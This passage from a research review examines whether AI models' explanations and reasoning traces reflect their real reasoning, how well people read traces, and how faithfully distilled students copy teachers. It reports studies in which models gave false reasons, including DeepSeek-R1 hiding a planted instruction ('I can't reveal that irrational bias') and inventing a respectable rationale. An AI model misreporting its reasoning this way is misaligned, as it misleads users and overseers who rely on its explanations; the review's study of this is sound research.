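In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing four men inside, or swerve and kill four women with the same range of professions who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude cited the principle of not actively causing harm, and GPT-5.2 argued that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve.

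A principle of inaction would have given the same answer both times. Both times, the models chose the option in which the men die. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part, but that explanation is less convincing because two models from different companies made the same reversal.

When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex or age made no clear difference. Models seem to have had more trouble explaining how they used the relevant facts than admitting to a bias. These wider results don't support the idea, which the previous example might suggest, that models mainly hide socially sensitive motives. Among the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an explanation that mentioned neither race nor marital status, then predicted a high income for a white executive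 who had never married and a low one for a black executive who was divorced.

The term "highly misleading" may overstate the explanation's role, because the definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without it. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway. The errors clearly weren't independent, though. If five predictors were each wrong a fifth of the time for unrelated reasons, they would all be wrong on about one pair in 3,000.

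### Reasons a model can see but doesn't give

A model may give a false reason for its output because it can't detect the real one, or it may do so even when the real one is written in its reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the second case by planting text in the reasoning traces of three open models. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and each list had an item that almost always appeared. The planted text was an instruction to leave that item out, along with a reason. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

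The expected item appeared in over 99% of lists before the change but was usually missing afterwards. The researchers then asked the model why it had left the item out.

| Model | Planted reason | Item still listed | Planted reason not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 29.1% |
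| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 85.8% |

The models often made up respectable reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. In one published conversation, R1's reasoning about the follow-up question included a reference to the planted text, followed by the words "I can't reveal that irrational bias". R1 then told the user that the list favoured scientists whose main impact came later in the century.

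This failure differs from Claude's account of addition because the cause was in text R1 could read, not in hidden arithmetic. Qwen3-235B's results also suggest that the problem wasn't finding the cause. It disclosed 71% of the plausible reasons but only 18% of the extreme ones, and the offensiveness of a reason shouldn't have mattered so much if the model couldn't find the cause. Training models to be agreeable may have made them less likely to repeat offensive reasons.

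The exact rates are less certain. Hao and colleagues say in one place that the follow-up went only to models that had dropped the item, and in another that it went to all of them. If it went to all of them, R1 may have disclosed as many as 63% of the plausible reasons that worked, instead of 35%, though its figure for extreme reasons would hardly change. The standard for disclosure was also strict. A reply counted only if it repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so "I had already decided to leave him out" would not have counted. Yet that might have been the most accurate answer, because the planted text contained a command as well as a reason, and the model might have left Einstein off the list because of the command alone.

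The published conversations may also exaggerate how readily models conceal things, because a system prompt told R1 that users could not see its thinking without its permission. In another example, the researchers put the extreme text in the user's message instead, and R1 openly said it had left out Abraham Lincoln because the user told it to.

The gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* come mostly from questions about patients, employees and incomes, where a model has no obvious reason to misreport. The paper leaves open whether explanations are as informative when a model has a reason to misreport, and R1's answer about Einstein suggests they may not be.

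## How well do people understand a model from its reasoning and explanations?

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if readers misunderstand it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, other language models used the explanations to predict a model's behavior, so the results don't show what a person would learn from them. Experiments with people suggest that reading a model's reasoning raises their confidence more reliably than their accuracy.

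### Finding the sentence that mattered

People who read a reasoning trace form a story about which steps led to which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether such stories match what happens when the model writes. The researchers collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school-level word problems. They picked a target sentence in a trace, removed one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again. A second language model scored how similar the old and new versions were. If their meanings clearly differed, the researchers concluded that the target depended on the removed sentence. The reasoning models always generated the most likely next token, so random variation could not have caused the difference.

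Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a trace up to the target and marked four earlier sentences. Removing only one of the four changed the target, and participants had to pick that sentence. As a hint, they saw the beginning of the changed target.

Participants answered correctly 29.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no clear difference. They did better on R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). The Qwen figure is below chance, so something about those traces led people to the wrong sentence.

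On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. Levy and colleagues give the accuracy of these shared choices as 42% in their abstract and 40% in their results section. The lower figure is probably right, because 40% of 25 questions is 10, while 42% would be 10.5. The most popular answer was right on 20 of all 50 questions, also 40%. Guessing would get 12 or 13 right, so participants as a group did have some insight.

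In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restates the problem, and another is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would probably choose the restatement because it contains the 60 metres, but the right answer is the filler phrase. Without it, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target.

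### Did the reasoning change, or only the wording?

The sprint example doesn't establish Levy and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models use language under very different rules from people. The model could do without the restatement because the 60 metres was still in the question. Removing the filler phrase changed the next sentence, but the measurement covered only that sentence. The 60 metres may have appeared one sentence later, and the model may have multiplied the same three numbers.

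Another of their questions shows the problem more clearly. Carla is downloading a file when her computer restarts, and she has to begin again. In the target sentence, the model asks whether she loses all her progress. Most participants chose the sentence that mentions the restart, a sensible guess about why the model raised the issue. The right answer was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." When the researchers removed that sentence, the model replaced it with a near copy, "Let me break it down step by step", and it might have asked about Carla's progress soon afterwards.

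Some of the other examples are harder to dismiss. In a problem about discounted glasses, removing the opening words "Okay, let's see" made the model start to state its conclusion where it had originally written "Wait, is that right?" Whether a model checks its work can affect its answer, and no reader would expect the check to depend on those opening words. But the words may have had only a small effect on the probabilities, because when a model always writes its most likely next token, a tiny change can switch it from one sentence to another. The method can also miss large effects, since a removal that made the target much less likely would count as having no effect if the target remained the model's first choice.

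Participants could have avoided at least one mistake by reading more carefully. In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most people chose an early sentence containing the "four times" fact. But the sentence just before the target repeated that fact, so the earlier one was unnecessary. The right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep."

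The experiment is good evidence that people can't predict which deletion will change a model's next sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer. Researchers could test for that misunderstanding more directly by counting only the deletions that change a calculation or the final answer. The word problems were also so easy that both models solved all of them. If written reasoning follows the computation most closely when a model needs that reasoning to solve the problem, readers might do better with traces from harder problems.

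### Predicting the model's next answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a simulation test with 28 student volunteers, who saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In one example, GPT-4 answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asked whether they could if someone altered them to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. Participants guessed first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them.

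With the explanations, participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With about 700 guesses in each phase, a two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance. The explanations also always came second, so practice may have helped. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour, but their human results support this only weakly. On the normalized scale, the gain is about 5%, less than half the smallest gain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, although that study used different questions and models.

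The type of follow-up question affected people's accuracy more than whether they saw an explanation. When the follow-up added background facts to the original question, accuracy was 76% without explanations and 82% with them. When it changed an assumption, as with the altered Oscars, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than a coin toss. Readers can't necessarily predict what GPT-4 would conclude about altered Oscars from an explanation of why ordinary ones would make bad bowling pins.

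Participants also wrote down how they made their guesses. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied to the follow-up, and could mislead when they contained a detail that only seemed relevant. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

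Hong and Roth gave the same task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. With explanations, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. This comparison overstates the models' gains relative to people's because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose. On one set of follow-ups, GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%, but the share of questions GPT-3.5 declined also fell from 43% to 9%. If GPT-3.5 had tossed a coin instead of declining, its gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33. People gained one point on follow-ups of that type.

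The human and model predictions matched only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so it is doubtful that language models can stand in for people in these tests. A high simulatability score from model predictors shows that an explanation contains useful information, but people may not be able to use it.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Extra confidence does the most harm when it leads people to accept a wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make answers easier to check. Both studies came before reasoning models, whose traces might make checking easier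 because they show each step, or harder because they are long.

Palod and colleagues tested people on problems they mostly couldn't solve themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed each eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each group of 25 saw different material alongside the answers.

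| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is what a good explanation should achieve. The results for explanations defending the answer fit the conclusion better, because people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. But each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so a rise from 54% to 58% could easily be chance. So could the lower rate for arguments on both sides, which the researchers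 recommend as the best format.

People accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when a trace seemed to help them understand how the AI had reached it, and 36% of the time when it didn't. This impression was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. The published figures imply that about 45% of the answers were wrong when people found the trace helpful, compared with about 56% when they didn't.

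The participants rated the explanations defending the answer as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it. They found 83% of these helpful, compared with 56.5% of the raw traces, which people also found the least interpretable in a 100-person rating study by Bhambri and colleagues. But DeepSeek V3, a different model, wrote the explanations after R1 had answered, so people felt they understood R1 best when they read text that R1 hadn't written. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that ratings measure plausibility, and this result is an unusually clear example. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones.

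There is some evidence that giving people something to check helps. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. But people may not act on their doubts. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links the claims in a model's answers about research papers to supporting evidence. In a writing task with 26 participants, people reported trusting the model less when using the interface, but their reliance on its text did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that learning the interface in limited time may have left people with less attention for editing. If so, the interface had not yet made checking easier, and the result doesn't count strongly against Vasconcelos and colleagues.

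### Errors that readers miss

People who agree with an answer can overlook a flaw in the reasoning behind it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one explanation each, which justified a model's moral judgement of a situation described by a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail.

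Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the apparent detections were probably lucky guesses. Participants who spotted a flaw rated their trust in the model at 1.99 out of 7 on average, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations.

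The low rate for missing steps matters because a chain of thought that conceals a hint usually misleads by omission. Park and colleagues' participants could at least compare the explanation with the picture and text, while a reader of a real chain may have no way of knowing what the model left out. Some participants may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to mention. But the question asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error, and people reading a chatbot's answer for their own purposes may be less watchful.

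Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "definitely" or "might". People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones, but their trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the difference could come from fewer false alarms when the tone was confident. But the effect was largest for explanations with missing steps, where readers most needed to be suspicious.

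### What makes long traces hard to check

Park and colleagues' explanations were written for people to read, but raw traces can run to hundreds of steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users of reasoning models a trace containing errors and asked what made it hard to check. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. Four said they couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises because the model corrected itself, branched off or revised earlier steps. One noticed that the model seemed to forget its earlier logic.

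The users also looked for errors in different ways. One started by judging whether the model's plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third treated repetition as a sign of trouble. To verify a claim, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew. Nine people and one example are too few to establish how common these problems are, but they suggest why access to a full trace may not be enough. Even if every step is visible, a reader has to work out which steps the model later abandoned, which ones the answer depends on, and whether those are true.

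The users Chen and colleagues studied wanted shorter traces with the assumptions and turning points highlighted. The researchers built a tool that flags possible errors and draws the links between steps, and they report that it helped people find mistakes and their causes. But people don't always prefer the formats that help them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step traces were better for checking. With the preferred formats, people more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to verify. A developer who chose a format by asking users which they preferred could therefore make errors harder to find.

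## Does a student that copies its teacher's answers compute them in the same way?

A developer can pass on what a model has learned by training a student on the model's answers alone. These answers don't include the teacher's method, so the student has to learn its own method of producing them. In experiments, students often fail to reproduce all of their teacher's answers, and even close agreement is weak evidence that they compute those answers in the same way.

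### What the teacher's probabilities add

In the method of Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives each answer i a score, zᵢ, and then converts the scores into the probabilities that the student learns from:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even without changing their order.

Suppose a teacher model classifies handwritten digits as 2, 3 or 7. It gives scores of 9, 3 and 0 to an image of a 2 that looks slightly like a 3, and scores of 9, 0 and 3 to an image of a 2 that looks slightly like a 7.

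| Image | Temperature | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 99.74% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| First | 3 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Second | 1 | 99.74% | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| Second | 3 | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% |

The label is "2" for both images, so a student that trains on labels learns to lower its scores for 3 and 7 on both. A student that trains on the teacher's probabilities also learns that the first image resembles a 3 and the second a 7. If the student splits the remaining 15.6% evenly between 3 and 7 at temperature 3, training will raise its score for 3 and lower its score for 7 on the first image, and do the reverse on the second. At temperature 1, the small probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training, which is why Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature.

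The student minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

L = (1 − α) T² H(p, q) + α H(y, q₁)

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the raised temperature, y is the correct label, and q₁ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1. H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the target. The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures, and α sets the weight on the correct label. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when this weight was much smaller than the weight on the teacher's probabilities.

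In one experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its mistakes came from a bias against answering "3", and when the researchers corrected this with a single adjustment, it recognised 98.6% of the threes. They chose the adjustment that worked best on the test set, so the second figure slightly overstates the student's accuracy. The student had learned roughly what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

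Developers who want to copy a commercial model rarely get the teacher's probabilities. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) notes that providers often withhold them, and that different families of models divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be matched token for token. The student therefore usually trains on sampled text, which shows only the token chosen at each point. If the teacher in the example returned only a digit, a developer would need about 400 queries, on average, to get a 3 for the first image, and about 8,000 to get a 7. A single reply is therefore little better than a label, although repeated sampling would eventually recover the probabilities.

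### How closely students match their teachers

A perfect copy would give the teacher's answer to every question. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested how close students come to this. They measured fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of test inputs on which teacher and student prefer the same answer. The other measure, the average KL divergence, compares all the probabilities:

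KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so it can detect that a student assigns 60% probability to an answer when its teacher assigns 99%.

On handwritten digits, a small network that learned from another of the same design reached over 99% agreement with it. The teacher was only about 85% accurate, so the student must have copied most of its mistakes. Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. A 56-layer network agreed with a teacher of the same design on less than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to its training data. When the teacher was a group of five such networks, the best student reached 86% agreement.

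Even these figures overstate how much the students took from their teachers, because two accurate models will often agree just by being right. If one model is 95% accurate and another is 75% accurate, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on a different teacher. In many cases, these students agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

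When a network learned from an identical one, additional training images raised its agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. The student had been more accurate than the teacher, which is only possible if the two disagree. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also studied networks that learned from identical teachers, and found that those with higher fidelity gained more from distillation, though none reached 100% fidelity. Fidelity and accuracy can therefore rise together or move in opposite directions, depending on what the researchers vary, so we can't judge from a student's accuracy how well it copied its teacher.

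### Why the students fell short

Stanton and colleagues could rule out that the students were too small to represent what their teachers had learned, because many of the students had the same design as their teachers. When the teacher was a group of networks, doubling the student's depth raised their agreement by only two or three percentage points.

The researchers mainly blamed optimisation, the process that adjusts the student's weights. In a simpler experiment, they gave a 20-layer student the same architecture as its teacher, so a matching set of weights existed. Ordinary training didn't find it. The student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on, and training it for about 17 times as long raised this to 83%. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still led to a poor match when the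 teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture, but agreement reached nearly 100% when they made up three eighths.

Optimisation can't be the whole explanation, however. With the standard training images, 56-layer students matched their teachers almost perfectly on those images but agreed with them on at most about 85% of new ones. These students had learned a different rule that fitted the same examples. Training on more varied images would rule out some of these alternative rules, but Stanton and colleagues found that it also made the teacher harder to match during training.

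The 20-layer experiment also compared the students' internal activity with their teachers'. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, students scored between 0.89 and 0.95 at different depths, yet they disagreed with their teachers on about 23% of test images. The high scores don't show that the students had copied the teacher's computation, because networks of the same design trained on the same images might score highly without any distillation.

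Stanton and colleagues studied mostly image classifiers. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They found that distillation made the smallest students considerably more accurate, but found no reliable link between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. They conclude that distillation may not preserve the teacher's "structured decision-making process".

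Their evidence for this is weak. The correlations seem to be based on how much each student improved, so a student that was already good and agreed with its teacher almost everywhere would count against a link. They measured reasoning fidelity with BLEU, which scores how much the word sequences in two texts overlap. BLEU would give a low score to two models that both add in columns if one wrote "start with the ones" and the other wrote "begin on the right", and a perfect score to two models that wrote the same sentence but did different arithmetic internally.

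### Copying the style of ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's replies, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained their own imitators, with up to 13 billion weights, on conversations people had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's replies at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.

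The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after. A second reply from ChatGPT used a list in 83% of these cases. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked about two machine learning methods, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong throughout. The raters were not experts and could easily have missed such errors.

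Narrow imitation worked much better than imitating general conversations. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before training, 15 after imitating general conversations, and 27 after imitating ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 similar questions, compared with 31 for ChatGPT itself. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that a modest amount of imitation mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. They also warn that training a model to give answers it has no basis for may teach it to guess. If so, a student could reproduce its teacher's confident explanations without the knowledge behind them.

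### What changed with reasoning distillation

These results come from small 2023 models trained on chat replies. Developers have since turned to reasoning distillation, typically keeping only the teacher's reasoning traces that led to correct answers. The student then sees a worked method for each problem, though the teacher may not have computed its answer that way. Today's students are also much stronger before distillation begins.

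Kajitsuka and colleagues found that this second change matters a great deal. They repeated earlier experiments on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and added a comparison missing from the original work. Most of the students did worse after distillation than before it. The cause isn't known, but the students may have forgotten some of what they knew, for instance, or the teacher's written working may have been worse than the material they had already trained on.

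The earlier work concerned the capacity gap, in which a student learns less from a very capable teacher than from a weaker one. Ramesh and colleagues also saw this when a student with 1.5 billion weights learned more from a teacher with 7 billion than from one with 14 billion. To test how much the gap matters in practice, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects that people swap, on which teachers outperformed students by more than 30 percentage points.

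When the two teachers differed in size, distillation consistently helped on 11 of these tasks, and 8 of those showed signs of a capacity gap. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning, it consistently helped on 10 tasks, and only 2 of those showed signs of a gap. The researchers conclude that the gap "does not consistently dominate", which is fair for the two comparisons combined but understates how often it appeared when teachers differed in size. Most results come from a single training run and about 100 test questions per task, so the result for any one task could be due to chance.

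When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the weaker teacher's, largely because it solved more problems and so supplied more training examples. On two tasks where the stronger teacher had supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many examples, its students' advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers kept only the problems both teachers had solved. The number of correct examples seems to have helped the students more than the quality of the stronger teacher's reasoning.

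### Reading a simple model in place of a complex one

Some researchers train a simple student model to copy a complex one so that they can interpret the student. If the two give nearly the same answers, the researchers treat the student, often called a surrogate, as an explanation of the complex model.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes an early version, a program called TREPAN that fits a decision tree to a neural network. A decision tree sorts each case through a series of questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above a certain level, until it reaches an answer. TREPAN has the network classify real and invented cases, then adds questions where they should most reduce disagreement with the network. A branch that receives 40% of cases and differs from the network on 10% of them has a priority of 0.4 × 0.1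 = 0.04. TREPAN would first extend a branch that receives 10% of cases and differs on half of them, because its priority is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

With at most 15 questions each, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases in four data sets. On heart disease, the network was 84.5% accurate, the extracted tree 81.8%, and a tree built directly from the patient records by a standard method 71.0%. An extracted tree can therefore be a good replacement for a network. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* points out that accuracy is what matters if the simple model will replace the network. But people who want to use the tree to understand the network need to know whether the two rely on the same things.

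High agreement between a student and its teacher doesn't establish that they compute their answers in the same way. For example, a network might reject loan applicants who earn less than £30,000, while a tree fitted to it rejects applicants who rent their homes. The two would agree on most applicants if nearly everyone earning less than £30,000 rented and nearly everyone else didn't.

| Applicant | Income | Home | Network | Tree |
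|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test case 1 | £18,000 | Rented | Reject | Reject |
| Test case 2 | £26,000 | Rented | Reject | Reject |
| Test case 3 | £41,000 | Owned | Accept | Accept |
| Test case 4 | £75,000 | Owned | Accept | Accept |
| New case 1 | £75,000 | Rented | Accept | Reject |
| New case 2 | £18,000 | Owned | Reject | Accept |

The tree's fidelity on the test cases is 100%, but it uses the wrong feature. A rejected applicant who trusted it would try to buy a house when she needed a higher income. A thousand more test cases would not reveal the error if every low earner among them rented. TREPAN has some protection against this error because it fills in each feature of its invented cases separately, so those cases would probably include high earners who rent. But Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real records, in which features are often correlated.

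Even two rules that agree on every possible input can involve different computations, as carrying the 1 and Claude's way of adding do.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should not rely on surrogates. If the simpler surrogate matched the complex model perfectly, nobody would need the complex model. If it matches 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and users can't trust any explanation without knowing which ones are wrong.

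Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that this model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The linear model could then use race to predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS doesn't use race. She suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and using models that people can read directly. She says a three-rule model based on age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS.

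Her argument about the 90% is less convincing than the one about COMPAS, because a user can run both models on the case in question and discard the explanation if their answers differ. But the user can't check this way whether two models that give the same answer do so for the same reason, and the loan example shows that they may not.

A surrogate meant to explain only one decision may not need to match the whole model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed a method based on this idea, called LIME. It generates inputs similar to the one being explained, runs the original model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. LIME treats the features with the largest weights as the most important for that decision.

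Suppose a bank's model accepts anyone with an income of at least £30,000 or savings of at least £50,000. It rejects an applicant with an income of £28,000 and no savings, and she asks why. Among similar applicants, with incomes between £25,000 and £32,000 and savings below £5,000, only income affects the result. A linear model fitted to them would correctly show that a modest pay rise would help her and that saving a few hundred pounds would not. It would be wrong about retired applicants with large savings, but she didn't ask about them. It would also mislead her if she were about to inherit £60,000, because the bank's model would then accept her on her savings alone.

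The reply therefore works if the question is local and the generated inputs cover the changes the person cares about. Neither is guaranteed, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the explanation also depends on which inputs the method happens to sample. LIME can avoid the mistake in the loan example by varying income and housing separately. It can't settle a dispute like the one over COMPAS this way, because it can't vary race in a model that doesn't take race as an input.

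## Which parts of a reasoning trace does a student learn from?

A reasoning trace seems to give a student a method, which answers alone leave out. But the student could also benefit in ways that depend little on the trace's content, such as learning to check its work or using more tokens to compute an answer. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by damaging traces in different ways and measuring how much worse the students trained on them do.

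### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from random weights to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the one that appears to lie on the best route. Each line records a cell that the algorithm added to its list or finished with, so a program can check every step.

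A model trained on 500,000 mazes with only their correct paths solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same kind. A second model, trained with each maze's own trace before the path, solved 79.9%. A third, trained with the trace of an unrelated maze before the correct path, solved 83.3%, although none of the traces it wrote were valid for the maze it was solving. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the model trained with unrelated traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained with correct traces. A repeat with different starting weights gave a similar gap.

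This is strong evidence that a trace can help a student without being about the problem. It doesn't show that the model trained on correct traces ignored their content. In the first kind of maze, 97.7% of that model's correct paths came with a fully valid trace. In a related test, accuracy fell from 67.8% on mazes that needed traces of familiar length to 16.2% on mazes that needed much longer ones. The second group of mazes was also harder, but we would expect such a fall in a model that takes its path from its trace, because one error in a long search can spoil the result. The model trained on unrelated traces had no reason to rely on the traces it wrote, so errors in them could do no harm. Relying on its traces may be part of the reason the model trained on correct ones did worse.

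However, the correct-trace model could improve without keeping its traces valid. Reinforcement learning later raised its accuracy on random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

It isn't clear why unrelated traces helped so much more than answers alone. The model might have learned general facts about grids from them, such as which cells are neighbours, or used the extra tokens for computation, as some commercial models did with filler tokens in arithmetic. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it. They also found that swapping only some of the traces reduced accuracy, which recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Perhaps a student can learn either to use its traces or to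 ignore them, and training on a mixture makes both harder to learn.

The advantage disappeared when the student was Qwen3-8B, which had already trained on ordinary text. On mazes with many long corridors, it solved 78.2% after training on answers alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with unrelated ones. Unrelated traces did worse than answers alone on four of the five kinds of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues say their findings may carry over to such models, because training on unrelated traces greatly improved Qwen's scores from before this training. But training on answers alone also improved them greatly, so the unrelated traces seem to have added almost nothing.

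### Wrong steps with the right answer

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar test on questions in ordinary language. One question lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs and asks where else he worked while at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace gives the relation between the dates ("during") and then quotes the fact about the museum. An incorrect trace gives the wrong relation and quotes the wrong fact, such as a job that ended in 1960. Both kinds of training example end with the right answer.

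The table shows the percentage of questions that each student then answered correctly.

| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates (CoTemp QA) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Overlapping dates (CoTemp QA) | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Overlapping dates (CoTemp QA) | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Web searches (MARCO) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
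| Web searches (MARCO) | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
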